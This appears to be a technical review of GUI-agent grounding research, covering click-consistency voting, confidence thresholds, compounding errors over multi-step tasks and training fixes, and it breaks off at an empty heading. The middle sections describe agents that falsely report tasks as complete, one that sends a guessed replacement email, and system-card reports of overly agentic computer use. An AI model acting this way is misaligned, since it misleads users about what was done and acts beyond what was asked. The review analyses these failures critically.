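Measuring agreement among a model's repeated answers requires no access to its internals, so it also works with closed models. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement to choose a better click, with a method called GUI-RC. GUI-RC asks the model to locate the same target 64 times. The model answers with a box or a point, and GUI-RC expands each point into a 50-pixel square. Each box or square adds one vote to every pixel it covers. GUI-RC then picks the area with the most votes, or the largest such area if there is a tie.

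If 40 of the 64 boxes overlap on the gear and 24 overlap on the wrench beside it, GUI-RC clicks the gear. The 40 votes are also a rough measure of confidence.

| Model | Answers with | Change on ScreenSpot-V2 (points) | Change on ScreenSpot-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | Box | +2.75 | +1.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Box | +2.52 | +3.41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Box | +2.04 | +4.17 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Point | +0.95 | +0.26 |
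| InternVL3-8B | Point | +0.71 | −0.82 |
| InternVL3-2B | Point | +0.16 | +0.30 |
| UGround-V1-7B | Point | 0.00 | +0.13 |

Du and colleagues claim a typical gain of 2 to 3 percentage points, but the average on ScreenSpot-V2 is 1.3. Models that answer with a point on the screen gained less than half a percentage point on average, which is a small improvement for generating 64 answers. The abstract also lists Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score as 83.57%, but that is OS-Atlas's score. Qwen's score in the detailed results is 82.63%.

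*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) uses agreement between a model's answers to decide when to stop. It takes ten answers, groups them into regions and calculates how spread out they are. The user sets a limit on the share of accepted clicks that may be wrong, and SafeGround uses examples with known answers to find a threshold for accepting clicks that meets this limit. It allows for the error rate in the examples differing from the true rate by chance. If 50 of 200 accepted examples were wrong, for instance, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 31%, so the threshold would meet a limit of 34% but not one of 30%.

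When the spread is too large, SafeGround passes the request to a stronger model. With Holo1.5-7B as the first model and Gemini as the second, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro reached 58.66%, which was 5.38 points higher than Gemini alone. That test allowed up to 34% of the accepted clicks to be wrong, which may be acceptable for opening a search result but is far too high for making a payment. The limit is guaranteed only if new requests resemble the examples used to set the threshold.

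### What if the model makes the same mistake every time?

Agreement measures how much the model's answers vary, and a shortcut can make them vary little. Suppose an agent has to delete a draft email but always clicks the "Drafts" folder because the word matches. All ten clicks land on the folder and form a single region. Wang and colleagues' measures of spread are at or near their minimum, so SafeGround treats the click as safe. GUI-RC also clicks the folder, because all 64 votes fall there.

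Digit probabilities have the same weakness, because the repeated answers are sampled from them. If the model puts nearly all its probability on the folder's coordinates, the entropy is low and the samples agree. This may also be why Li and colleagues learned no more from ten samples than from the digit probabilities of a single answer.

Training a model to agree with itself could make the problem worse. Du and colleagues rewarded models for matching the consensus of their own answers, without telling them which answers were correct. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 from 80.11% to 85.14%, so the consensus was evidently right often enough to help. But the same reward favours a wrong answer when most of the model's answers agree on it. The trained models' answers also varied less, and the researchers had to sample them more randomly before voting helped again.

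A better check would change the cue between answers, as the tests for shortcuts do. If the click moves when only the folder's label changes, the agreement between the original answers was misleading.

### What about missing elements?

None of these studies tested its confidence signal on requests for elements that aren't on the screen. Their confidence results come from ScreenSpot, ScreenSpot-V2 and ScreenSpot-Pro, where every instruction has a visible target. Du and colleagues say only that GUI-RC is unlikely to fix clicks that match no element, because it assumes the model can recognise the target to some extent.

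The probabilities a model assigns to coordinate digits may be a poor guide to whether a click is wrong. They show how sure the model is about where to click once it has started writing a position, but don't directly show whether it should click at all. If an agent is looking for a "Download invoice" button that isn't there, its clicks might scatter across repeated attempts, which would be a useful warning. But it might also click a "Download receipt" button every time, assigning high probability to each digit.

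The closest evidence is about when agents stop, rather than their confidence scores. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that a mobile agent stopped far too rarely on trap tasks, and that ordinary fine-tuning then made it stop too often.

HyperClick's training could include requests for missing elements with little change, since the target confidence would be 0 wherever the model clicked. Testing the existing signals would be even simpler. A researcher could compare the confidence of clicks on the about 1,200 requests for missing elements in GUI-HalluBench with that of correct clicks on ordinary requests.

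## What happens to these errors over a task of many steps?

A real task, such as finding an invoice and sending it to an accountant, takes many steps, and each step starts from the screen the last one left. An agent may notice an early error and correct it, or the error may make every later step wrong.

### One missing button, several steps later

Suppose an agent has to email the March invoice from an online shop to an accountant, but the order page has no "Download invoice" button. The run might go like this:

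1. The agent writes "I'll click the Download invoice button" and clicks a blank part of the page. Nothing changes.
2. Its history now includes "clicked Download invoice", so the agent assumes that the file is on the computer and opens the downloads folder.
3. The folder contains an older file called "invoice.pdf". The agent takes it for the March invoice and attaches it to an email.
4. The agent sends the email and reports that the task is complete.

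Only the first click targets an element that doesn't exist. The later clicks all land on real elements and would make sense if the history were right, but the accountant still gets the wrong invoice.

The history can mislead the agent because it may record what the agent meant to do, not what happened. In Jin and colleagues' answer format, the agent gives an action and a summary of that action together, before it gets the next screenshot. The summary is then added to the history. If a click did nothing, the next screenshot may show this, but the agent has to notice it and trust the screenshot over its own summary.

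Researchers have found similar errors in real runs. Choi and colleagues describe an agent that had to play a video stream in the media player VLC. It opened the right dialog, missed the Play button and assumed it had finished. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure by Qwen3-VL-8B, which had to turn off Wi-Fi. It reached the switch, left Wi-Fi on and declared the task complete.

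Gaps in the history can cause errors too. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, an agent needed a web address that it had copied earlier, but the address wasn't in its history and it didn't use the correct paste command. Instead, it typed an address it had made up from text on the current screen. The researchers compare this to an injection attack, in which text on a page controls what an agent does.

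A good history doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Another agent was entering a PIN and concluded that it had to enter the third digit, even though the screen clearly showed that it had already typed three.

### How quickly do errors add up?

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is

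*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of getting a step right (%) | 5 steps (%) | 10 steps (%) | 20 steps (%) | 50 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 59.0 | 34.9 | 12.2 | 0.5 |
| 95 | 77.4 | 59.9 | 35.8 | 7.7 |
| 99 | 95.1 | 90.4 | 81.8 | 60.5 |

By this formula, an agent would have to get about 99.5% of its steps right to complete nine out of ten 20-step tasks.

The formula underestimates the chance of success if the agent can recover from errors. Suppose it gets 95% of steps right and repairs 60% of its errors. Then only 2% of its steps leave an unrepaired error, and its chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 35.8% to 66.8%. This calculation ignores the extra steps that repairs take, which matter if the agent's steps are limited.

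The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly across tasks. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its 20-step tasks but gets 90% of the steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is still 95%, but it completes about 56% of the tasks because the errors are concentrated in half of them.

Correlated errors can also make recovery less likely. An agent that clicks the "Drafts" folder because of a matching word will probably click it again on a second attempt. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-VL-8B had to change the screen brightness but kept scrolling through the wrong settings page until it ran out of steps.

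Their results also show that the simple multiplication can give very inaccurate predictions. They tested the same models on single steps from AndroidControl and on complete tasks in AndroidWorld, an environment where agents operate real Android apps. The prediction column shows the formula's result for the values in the first two columns.

| Model | AndroidControl steps right (%) | Average steps per AndroidWorld task | Predicted task success (%) | Actual task success (%) |
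|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 57.3 | 11.4 | 0.2 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.6 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 27.7 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.4 | 16.7 | Under 0.1 | 15.2 |

Recovery probably explains only part of this gap. The two tests use different tasks, and AndroidControl marks a step wrong if it differs from the recorded action, even when the step would have worked. AndroidWorld checks only the result. Its agents also choose from numbered elements instead of writing coordinates.

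GPT-5.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B are only about four points apart on single steps, but GPT-5.6 completes about twice as many tasks, possibly because it recovers better from its mistakes. Tests on recorded steps can't measure recovery because they give the agent a history of the correct actions, so it never has to continue from its own error.

### How often does a step contain a hallucination?

Jin and colleagues measured hallucination rates for three open agents from 2025, using their broad definition, which covers most avoidable errors. The agents answered the same error-prone queries, and three other models judged the answers.

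| Agent | Judged by Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Judged by Seed-1.8 (%) | Judged by Qwen3-VL-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5 | 56.6 | 56.7 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5 | 39.0 | 41.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3 | 38.5 | 40.2 |

The researchers' choice of queries probably makes these rates higher than on ordinary steps, so they shouldn't go into the formula for whole tasks. The comparison between agents also depends on the judge. With Gemini as the judge, GUI-Owl is 13 points above UI-TARS, but with Seed-1.8 they are almost level. Jin and colleagues don't report how many queries the set contains.

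The researchers chose these three judges from seven models using the test that compared judges' answers with people's labels. Seed-1.8 picked an accepted type 68.8% of the time, which puts it between Gemini and Qwen3-VL-Plus. The researchers don't state the minimum qualifying score.

For the final rates, the judges only had to decide whether an answer contained any hallucination, on the assumption that a judge that can tell the types apart should be reliable on this easier question. Seed-1.8 answered it correctly only 78.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 84.0% on answers labelled by one annotator and 62.4% on those labelled by another, while Gemini scored about 90% on both sets. The second annotator may have had harder cases or applied the rules differently.

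The judges' mistakes could have distorted the measured hallucination rates considerably. Their published precision and recall imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about 20% of valid answers in the qualifying test, and Qwen3-VL-Plus about 35%. If they made mistakes at the same rates in the final evaluation, correcting for them would lower UI-TARS's hallucination rate from 41.3% to about 29% under Gemini's verdicts, and from 40.2% to about 11% under Qwen3-VL-Plus's. The corrected rates are much further apart than the uncorrected ones.

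Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, misread the screen more often than the GUI specialists did, especially the relationships between elements. The specialists more often ignored the instruction for the current step. Jin and colleagues suggest that specialised training may make a model overconfident or weaken skills it had before.

Some of their other results support this finding. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given an instruction for each step in AndroidControl as well as the overall goal, the share of steps on which it chose the right type of action rose by 14.0 percentage points. The gains were smaller for the two specialists, at 10.9 points for GUI-Owl and 5.7 for UI-TARS. The order was the same on GUI-Odyssey, another set of phone tasks, so the specialists seem to make less use of step instructions. The pattern may not hold more widely, since the comparison includes only one general model and two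 specialists.

Ignoring a step instruction isn't always harmful. Jin and colleagues count it as a hallucination if an agent is told to click the back button on the screen but uses the system's back command instead, although both may lead to the same page. Ignoring an instruction is more serious in a modular agent, where the planner may plan the next step as if the model that acts had followed the instruction.

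### Does remembering earlier screens help?

Some agents can look up screenshots from recorded runs of similar tasks. In a June 2026 workshop paper, Choi and colleagues tested whether this helps GPT-5.4-mini, a small closed model, on 316 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of complete desktop computer tasks. Each task had a limit of 50 steps.

A language model read the record of each run and labelled four kinds of failure. One run can have several labels. In a "hidden operation" failure, the agent needed something not yet visible, such as a command in a closed menu, and didn't find it.

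| Memory | Task success (%) | Wrong goal or plan (%) | Misread screen (%) | Hidden operation (%) | Missed click (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 67.1 | 27.5 |
| Full screenshots | 20.4 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 78.8 | 36.1 |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 32.1 |
| Crops, narrower search and recovery examples | 27.2 | 67.1 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 22.5 |

Full screenshots reduced planning failures but increased hidden-operation failures and missed clicks. Choi and colleagues think the extra images distract the model with irrelevant elements. The agent may also have got further into its tasks and so had more chances to make the other errors. The small rise in task success and the small fall in misread screens could both be due to chance.

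In one case, the agent had to add a "dissolve" transition to a slide. Without memory, it tried the wrong menu. With full screenshots, it identified the right icon in the sidebar but clicked the wrong coordinates. A crop around the icon from an earlier run helped it click in the right place.

Besides using the crops, the best version searches only recordings related to the current part of the task, and when a detector flags an error, it looks up examples of how other runs recovered. In the VLC task, these examples led the agent to reopen the dialog with a keyboard shortcut and finish. Choi and colleagues attribute most of the drop in misread screens to the narrower search, but they made both changes at once, so the recovery examples may be partly responsible.

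These shares are for whole tasks, so they can be high even if errors are rare at each step. On WebForge, a benchmark of web tasks with the same limit, the same model had at least one missed click in 70% of tasks. If the errors were independent, an error rate of about 2.4% per step would produce that share over 50 steps.

The results also show why task success is a poor measure of hallucination. Adding the narrower search and recovery examples cut the share of tasks with a misread screen by more than half, from 68.3% to 32.3%, but the success rate rose by only 1.4 points. An agent that reads the screen correctly can still fail because it doesn't know where a command is. Another can invent a button, notice that nothing happened and still complete the task. Researchers have to examine the steps to detect either case. GPT-5.4-mini's scores are weak evidence of how larger models would do.

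### Can an agent predict what a click will do?

An agent could avoid some errors by using a world model to predict the result of each possible action before choosing one. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues examined two kinds of world model for phones. One is a diffusion model that draws the next screen as an image, and the other is Code2World, which writes it as HTML code.

Researchers have found that models that predict the next screen sometimes reproduce the current one even when the action would change it a lot, an error they call an identity shortcut. The copied screen is nearly correct when little changes, as when a checkbox gets a tick. But if the model predicts the same screen for "Delete account" and "Cancel", the agent can't use those predictions to choose between them.

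To count such copies, the researchers shrank screenshots to 64 by 64 grey pixels and measured the average change in brightness between them, where 0 means no change. They counted a prediction as a copy if it differed from the current screen by less than 0.08 and by less than the real next screen did. In a sample of 2,500 AndroidControl steps, copies were more common when the real change was larger.

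The scoring may produce part of that trend. Suppose a model always redraws the current screen with small flaws that amount to a change of 0.03. Its prediction counts as a copy when the real change is 0.30 but not when it is 0.02. The measured copying rate would then rise with the size of the real change, even though the model copies every time.

The evidence is also much stronger for the diffusion model. In Yu and colleagues' examples, it redrew the current screen with only slight changes even when the action opened a different app. Code2World rarely made such close copies. It typically produced a plausible page that didn't match the action's actual result, which is closer to hallucination than to copying.

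How much copying harms an agent is less clear. Both world models lowered single-step accuracy for all four agents tested, by 0.6 to 8.6 points. But the diffusion model, despite its tendency to copy, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate on complete AndroidWorld tasks from 27.7% to 33.9%. Yu and colleagues built a model that predicts a summary of the next screen instead of its pixels, and trained it to keep that prediction distinct from the current screen and from the results of other actions. The success rate on AndroidWorld was 40.2% with this training and 38.2% with a version trained only to match the real next screen, a difference of two or three tasks.

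### What do developers report?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, describes the model's tests and known risks. It reports a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour, comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.5, but an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings".

An overly agentic model takes actions that go beyond what the user asked for or allowed. Suppose an agent has to forward an email that isn't in the inbox. It could report the problem, or it could guess what the email said and send a replacement. Sending the replacement could do more harm than clicking on a blank part of the page, even though every click in the process lands on a real button. Anthropic's statement covers overly agentic behaviour in general, so it doesn't show how often models make errors about missing emails or buttons.

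Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains in computer use over Opus 4.8. Greater skill should reduce missed clicks, but it won't necessarily make a model stop when something is missing. A more capable agent may also be better at finding workarounds that the user didn't want.

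## Which changes to prompts and training reduce these errors?

Researchers have tried to reduce both kinds of error by changing the instructions in the prompt, the training data, the way the model reasons and the format of its answers. A change that reduces one error may not reduce another. For example, training a model to tell a gear icon from a wrench icon does not teach it to stop when neither is on the screen.

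### Listing the elements before answering

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to set up. Zhang and colleagues, who built GUI-HalluBench, prompted models to list every icon and piece of text on the screen with its coordinates, and then to answer from that list. A model that has just written down both "Tennis" and "Table Tennis" should be less likely to confuse them.

| Model | Confusable targets located, English (%) | Missing elements refused, English (%) | Average for both languages (%) |
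|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.2 → 50.4 | 69.4 → 70.2 | 57.2 → 58.7 |
| Claude Computer Use | 48.1 → 51.5 | 66.7 → 69.2 | 56.6 → 59.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.5 → 59.8 | 64.0 → 65.0 | 63.2 → 64.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2 → 65.3 | 67.8 → 68.5 | 66.0 → 67.7 |

The gains are small, but every score rose for all four models in both languages, so the prompt probably helps a little. Across the two languages, the models located about 2.5 points more of the confusable targets and refused 1.25 points more of the requests for missing elements. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that the effect is clearest for refusals. Qwen3-VL-8B located about 21 more targets out of 800 and refused about 8 more requests out of 1,200.

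The prompt's wording may have limited the gain. A model can't follow both the instruction to give a list and the later instruction to output only one set of coordinates. The prompt also still doesn't include an option to refuse.

Two other parts of the evidence are unusable. The paper gives an example in which Qwen3-VL-8B supposedly corrected its choice of search option, but it prints the same coordinates for the wrong answer and the right one. The breakdown by platform looks like a copying error, because InternVL's scores with the new prompt on mobile, desktop and web screens (59.8, 65.0 and 66.2) are the same as its scores for locating in English, refusing in English and locating in Chinese.

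The prompt requires no training, but it makes every click slower. One of the benchmark's example screens has at least 43 elements. If each element's entry takes about 30 tokens, the model writes about 1,300 tokens before an answer that needs only about 25.

Asking separately whether the request is feasible, as Kwak and colleagues tested, seems to help much more when the requested element is missing, though it also causes some refusals of feasible requests.

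### Training on missing and confusable elements

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on examples like those in their benchmark. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 66.0% to 73.0% and InternVL3.5-8B's from 63.2% to 69.1%. On English screens, Qwen refused 74.3% of requests for missing elements, up from 67.8%, and located 69.1% of confusable targets, up from 62.2%. Because it also located more targets, the model didn't simply become more inclined to refuse everything.

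The examples of missing and confusable elements made up less than 1% of the training data.

| Kind of example | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary grounding, from public datasets | 970,000 |
| General instructions and conversations | 176,000 |
| Questions about phone screens | 62,000 |
| Listing all the elements of a screen | 20,000 |
| Missing and confusable elements | 10,000 |

Any of these groups could have contributed to the gain. Zhang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, training the same model on the same mixture without the last 10,000 examples.

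The training made the models much better at listing elements. The share of InternVL's boxes that matched a real element on English screens rose from 20.4% to 58.2%, but its refusals rose by only 3.9 points. After training, InternVL and Qwen were almost equally good at parsing, but Qwen refused 74.3% of English requests for missing elements, while InternVL refused 67.9%. This is more evidence that better parsing does little to increase refusals.

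The researchers left the image encoder and projector unchanged and adjusted only the language model, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The image vectors for a given screen therefore stayed the same, so the language model must have become better at using information that the vectors already contained.

### Did the models learn to refuse, or learn the test?

The training and test examples came from nearly the same process. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen3-Max proposed the elements for both sets, but only one person checked each training example. Zhang and colleagues took the two sets' screens from different sources and say the content doesn't overlap. If they are right, that rules out simple memorisation.

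It doesn't rule out a fine-tuned model learning the habits of the three models that wrote the items. If those models often suggest a battery saver, for example, the fine-tuned model could learn that a request for one is usually a trap, whatever is on the screen. This language prior would make it refuse even when a battery saver is there.

A blind baseline, meaning a program trained only on the instructions and answers from the 10,000 examples, could check for this. Always guessing "missing" is right 60% of the time. If the program did much better than that, the wording of the instructions must reveal the answer.

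The training may also have taught a formatting habit. If the training examples answered the benchmark's coordinates-only prompt with "No such icon", a model could score higher by learning that it can give this answer instead of coordinates, without getting any better at detecting that something is missing.

A test from another source, such as VenusBench-GD, would help show whether fine-tuning teaches a general skill at refusing. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B refused far less often on VenusBench-GD than on GUI-HalluBench, so if fine-tuning raised both scores, the skill would seem general. It may not carry over, since JEDI was trained on millions of refusal examples and still didn't refuse often on OSWorld-G.

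Even on the familiar kind of test, the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B failed to refuse about a quarter of the requests for missing elements.

### Training against a specific distractor

Ordinary training teaches a model where the right element is, but doesn't single out the element it is most likely to click by mistake. In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used contrastive learning to single out that element. They first examined the errors of ten grounding models on five datasets. Most wrong clicks landed on other elements instead of the background, and different models repeatedly chose the same wrong elements.

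That fits the BAMI paper, which attributed about half of one model's errors to similar or misleading elements. Shared errors also suggest that the models rely on the same misleading cues, although some targets may simply be hard to tell apart. Voting among several models would do little to correct an error they all make.

ConClick trains on 4,292 difficult pairs of a target and a distractor. One part of its objective ranks the target against several alternatives, and another compares it with a single distractor. A comparison of this kind usually takes the form

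loss = max(0, margin − (target's score − distractor's score)).

Suppose the margin is 1 and the model gives the gear a score of 2.0 and the wrench 1.6. The loss is 1 − (2.0 − 1.6) = 0.6, so training pushes the two scores apart. The loss is zero once the gear's score is at least 1 higher than the wrench's.

This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 54.71% to 66.03% on ScreenSpot-Pro, from 63.33% to 70.20% on OSWorld-G and from 83.72% to 86.28% on part of MMBench-GUI. The large rise on ScreenSpot-Pro from so few examples supports the view that many of this model's errors came from choosing the wrong element rather than clicking imprecisely. But every pair contains a valid target, so the model gets no practice in refusing when there is none.

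### Making the agent observe before it acts

Some hallucinations appear in an agent's reasoning before it clicks. Jin and colleagues therefore trained agents to reason in a fixed order borrowed from military decision-making, known as observe, orient, decide and act. An agent that has to press "Download invoice" would go through these steps:

1. **Observe:** It describes the layout, state and main elements of the screen.
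2. **Orient:** It compares the screen with the goal and the history to work out what it needs to do now.
3. **Decide:** It chooses an action and the part of the screen to act on.
4. **Act:** It writes the action, checks that it matches the reasoning, and summarises it for the history.

Requiring an agent to describe the screen first is meant to help it detect that the button is missing. In Jin and colleagues' example of the invented back arrow, the trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the screen as having no visible back button and used the phone's back command.

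The HalluClear training data has 9,000 examples. The agents first learn from 3,000 examples in which a larger model, Qwen3-VL-Max, wrote the reasoning, then train with reinforcement learning on the other 6,000. Two thirds of the examples come from the phone datasets AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, and the rest show web and desktop screens.

In the reinforcement learning stage, an answer earns up to 2 points for following the required format. It earns another point for the right type of action, plus 1 for the right position if that action is a click, or half a point for the right text if it involves typing. When the dataset's answer is a click, the possible totals for a well-formatted answer are:

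- **Right click:** 4 points
- **Click in the wrong place:** 3 points
- **Stopping the task:** 2 points

A wild click therefore gets a higher reward than stopping, unless the dataset's answer is to stop. The reward also gives format points for including a self-check, whether or not the check is correct. The check comes after the action in the same response, so it can flag a bad click but can't change it.

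### What did each part of HalluClear contribute?

Jin and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to measure what each adds. The hallucination rates below are based on Gemini 3 Flash's classifications for a set of error-prone queries, using the paper's broad definition. The "Pro" columns give accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B rate | Qwen2.5-VL-7B Pro | GUI-Owl-7B rate | GUI-Owl-7B Pro | UI-TARS-1.5-7B rate | UI-TARS-1.5-7B Pro |
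|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 22.6 | 54.5 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 43.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 39.2 | 17.3 | 34.0 | 39.1 | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 35.8 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 40.9 | 30.0 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuning with the fixed order | 29.3 | 18.3 | 26.9 | 43.3 | 29.1 | 41.6 |
| All three | 25.0 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 43.6 | 21.7 | 48.8 |

The full method cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate by 32.6 points, 18.4 of which came from plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also produced most of GUI-Owl's improvement, but only about a quarter of UI-TARS's. Adding the fixed order lowered the rate by 7 to 11 points in every comparison, and adding reinforcement learning lowered it by 3 to 7.

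The fixed order therefore seems to help, but the improvement may instead come from writing more, since the agent has to describe the screen, reason in three steps and check its answer. A researcher could separate the two explanations by training another version to write the same amount without a fixed order.

Plain fine-tuning made Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinate less but lowered its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 22.6% to 17.3%, a loss of about 84 of the 1,581 items. The same happened with UI-TARS. Most of the training examples are phone tasks, while ScreenSpot-Pro tests small targets in professional desktop programs. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can improve behaviour on familiar screens and worsen it on others. On ScreenSpot-V2, where many screens are simpler, Qwen's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.8%.

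Reinforcement learning without the fixed order recovered only 1.6 of the 5.3 points Qwen had lost, and the fixed order without reinforcement learning recovered 1.0. Using both raised Qwen's score by 14 points, to 31.3%. Jin and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with repairing the damage, but in Qwen most of the gain required both. In GUI-Owl, combining the two added much less beyond their separate gains, so it is too early for a general explanation.

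### How far did the hallucination rate really fall?

The rates fell according to all three judges. Their estimates of the drop are close for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ranging from 30.6 to 32.6 points, but differ more for GUI-Owl, where the drop was 33.2 points according to Gemini and 16.0 according to Seed-1.8.

Three features of the test could make the drop look larger than it would be in ordinary use.

First, the choice of queries can make retraining look more effective than it is. If researchers collect queries because the original agents often fail on them, a retrained agent will tend to do better on those queries simply because it makes different mistakes, even if it is just as fallible overall and does worse on other queries.

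The test queries also seem to come from the same kinds of phone data as most of the training examples. An agent can learn a dataset's conventions, such as recording the system's back command where the arrow on the screen would also work. When given step instructions on AndroidControl, the three agents matched 60.9%, 66.9% and 72.7% of the recorded actions before training, and between 87% and 89% after it. Such similar scores after training suggest that the agents learned the dataset's conventions in addition to better judgement.

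The judges receive the dataset's reference action, so they may approve an answer more readily when it matches. Qwen3-VL-Plus flagged only 26.1% of the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, but in the qualifying test it wrongly flagged a larger share of the valid answers. That test deliberately included valid answers that differed from the reference, which could explain the difference.

These caveats make the drop from 57.5% to 25.0% a poor predictor of results on other software. They don't mean that the training failed, since accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, which doesn't depend on a judge, also rose for all three agents. Jin and colleagues highlight a reduction in errors about the relations between elements, instructions and context. They don't claim a similar reduction in invented elements, apart from the example of the back arrow.

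### Training attention to agree with the instruction

Some grounding models choose where to click without writing coordinates. Microsoft's GUI-Actor gives each image patch an attention weight and clicks in a region with high weights. Ordinary training concentrates those weights on the correct element's box, but the model can still be relying on a shortcut, such as a matching word or a familiar position.

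In *Look Where You're Told*, Kim, Chen and colleagues at Amazon try to prevent this with Attention Cycle-Consistency, which adds three training penalties to the usual one for missing the target.

The first penalty tests whether the attended patches contain enough information to recover the instruction. If patch *i* has the vector *v*ᵢ and the weight *a*ᵢ, the method combines them into one vector,

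*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ,

and a small language model, GPT-2 medium, tries to write the original instruction from it. The penalty grows as the original words become less likely.

The next penalty closes the loop. The grounding model takes the reconstructed instruction and produces a second attention map, *B*. If the original map is *A*, the penalty is

½ × [KL(*A*‖*B*) + KL(*B*‖*A*)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

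Suppose the instruction is "open the settings" but the model attends to the wrench icon. GPT-2 might reconstruct the instruction as "open developer tools", which gets a high penalty because the wording differs from the original. But the reconstructed instruction also leads the model back to the wrench, so the two attention maps agree and the second penalty is low. Checking that the maps agree is therefore not enough to detect a wrong choice.

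A third penalty, the distance between the attention map's entropy and a target of 0.5, discourages attention that is spread too widely. A target this low favours attention close to a collapse onto a single patch, since an even spread over two patches has an entropy of 0.69, although Kim and colleagues say that the target prevents such a collapse. In practice, training only lowered the average entropy from 4.22 to 3.46, roughly equivalent to going from an even spread over 68 patches to one over 32.

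These are the accuracies before and after adding the method.

| Model | ScreenSpot-V2 (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | OSWorld-G (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor 2B | 86.24 → 86.71 | 44.59 → 44.78 | 52.48 → 54.43 |
| GUI-Actor 3B | 88.99 → 88.13 | 48.01 → 50.98 | 58.87 → 60.64 |
| GUI-AIMA 2B | 88.99 → 89.07 | 47.25 → 48.45 | 55.50 → 55.85 |
| GUI-AIMA 3B | 90.41 → 91.35 | 55.15 → 57.05 | 60.99 → 61.52 |

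Eleven of the twelve scores rose, but the average gain is only about one point. A change of random seed can produce differences of that size on ScreenSpot-V2. The 0.35-point gain on OSWorld-G amounts to two more correct items.

For GUI-Actor 3B on ScreenSpot-Pro, the reconstruction penalty alone brought accuracy to 50.16%. The penalty for inconsistent maps added 0.44 points (about seven items), and the entropy penalty added another 0.38 (about six). Most of the improvement seems to come from reconstructing the instruction.

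The share of attention inside the target's box rose from 12.8% to 17.3%, but more than four fifths of the attention still fell outside it.

Kim and colleagues present the method as a guard against superficial cues but test it only on ordinary benchmarks, where such cues often lead to the right answer. The method might even encourage word matching. If the instruction is "delete the draft", GPT-2 could recover the word "draft" more easily from the "Drafts" folder than from the bin icon. The usual penalty for missing the target discourages this, so the net effect is uncertain. Contrastive pairs would test the method better than ordinary benchmarks do.

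The method adds work only during training, because the software discards GPT-2 afterwards. It doesn't help with missing elements, because the weights in an attention map always add up to 1, so the map has a highest point even when nothing on the screen fits.

### Does choosing from a list prevent hallucination?

In another approach, the model picks one of the elements that a detector has found, as with Set-of-Mark, instead of generating coordinates itself. Ordinary software then clicks the centre of that element's box.

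Such a method is free of hallucination only in a narrow sense. It prevents most near misses and stray clicks, but not the two types of hallucination in GUI-HalluBench, where the model chooses a distractor or answers a request for something that isn't there.

Restricting a model's answers to real elements can make a click on an invented element more dangerous. Suppose an agent has to press "Download invoice", but the detector lists only "View order", "Download receipt" and "Cancel order". A model that writes coordinates might click a harmless blank area, but a model that must choose from the list has to activate one of the wrong buttons.

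The list can include "none of these" so that the model can refuse, but the model may not choose it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 rarely used its action for ending the task until the prompt reminded it to check. A model can also give a number that isn't on the list, as AppAgent did, though software can easily block that.

The detector sets an upper limit on accuracy. If it finds the target 90% of the time and the model then picks correctly 90% of the time, the agent succeeds on

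0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of requests. Parsing is still weak enough for this to matter. Even after fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B drew accurate boxes around only 59.3% of the elements on English screens, although a click can tolerate a less accurate box than that score requires. Dedicated detectors may do better.

Choosing among marked candidates mainly helps models that understand a screen better than they can point at it, such as GPT-5 in the tests by Jahin and Parvez. GPT-5 still got 13% of the items wrong with only two marked candidates. GUI-Actor chooses among patches, which is a looser version of the same idea because a patch can be blank. This doesn't prevent clicks on invented elements either, as GUI-Actor-7B's refusal rate on GUI-HalluBench shows.

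### Checking a click before sending it

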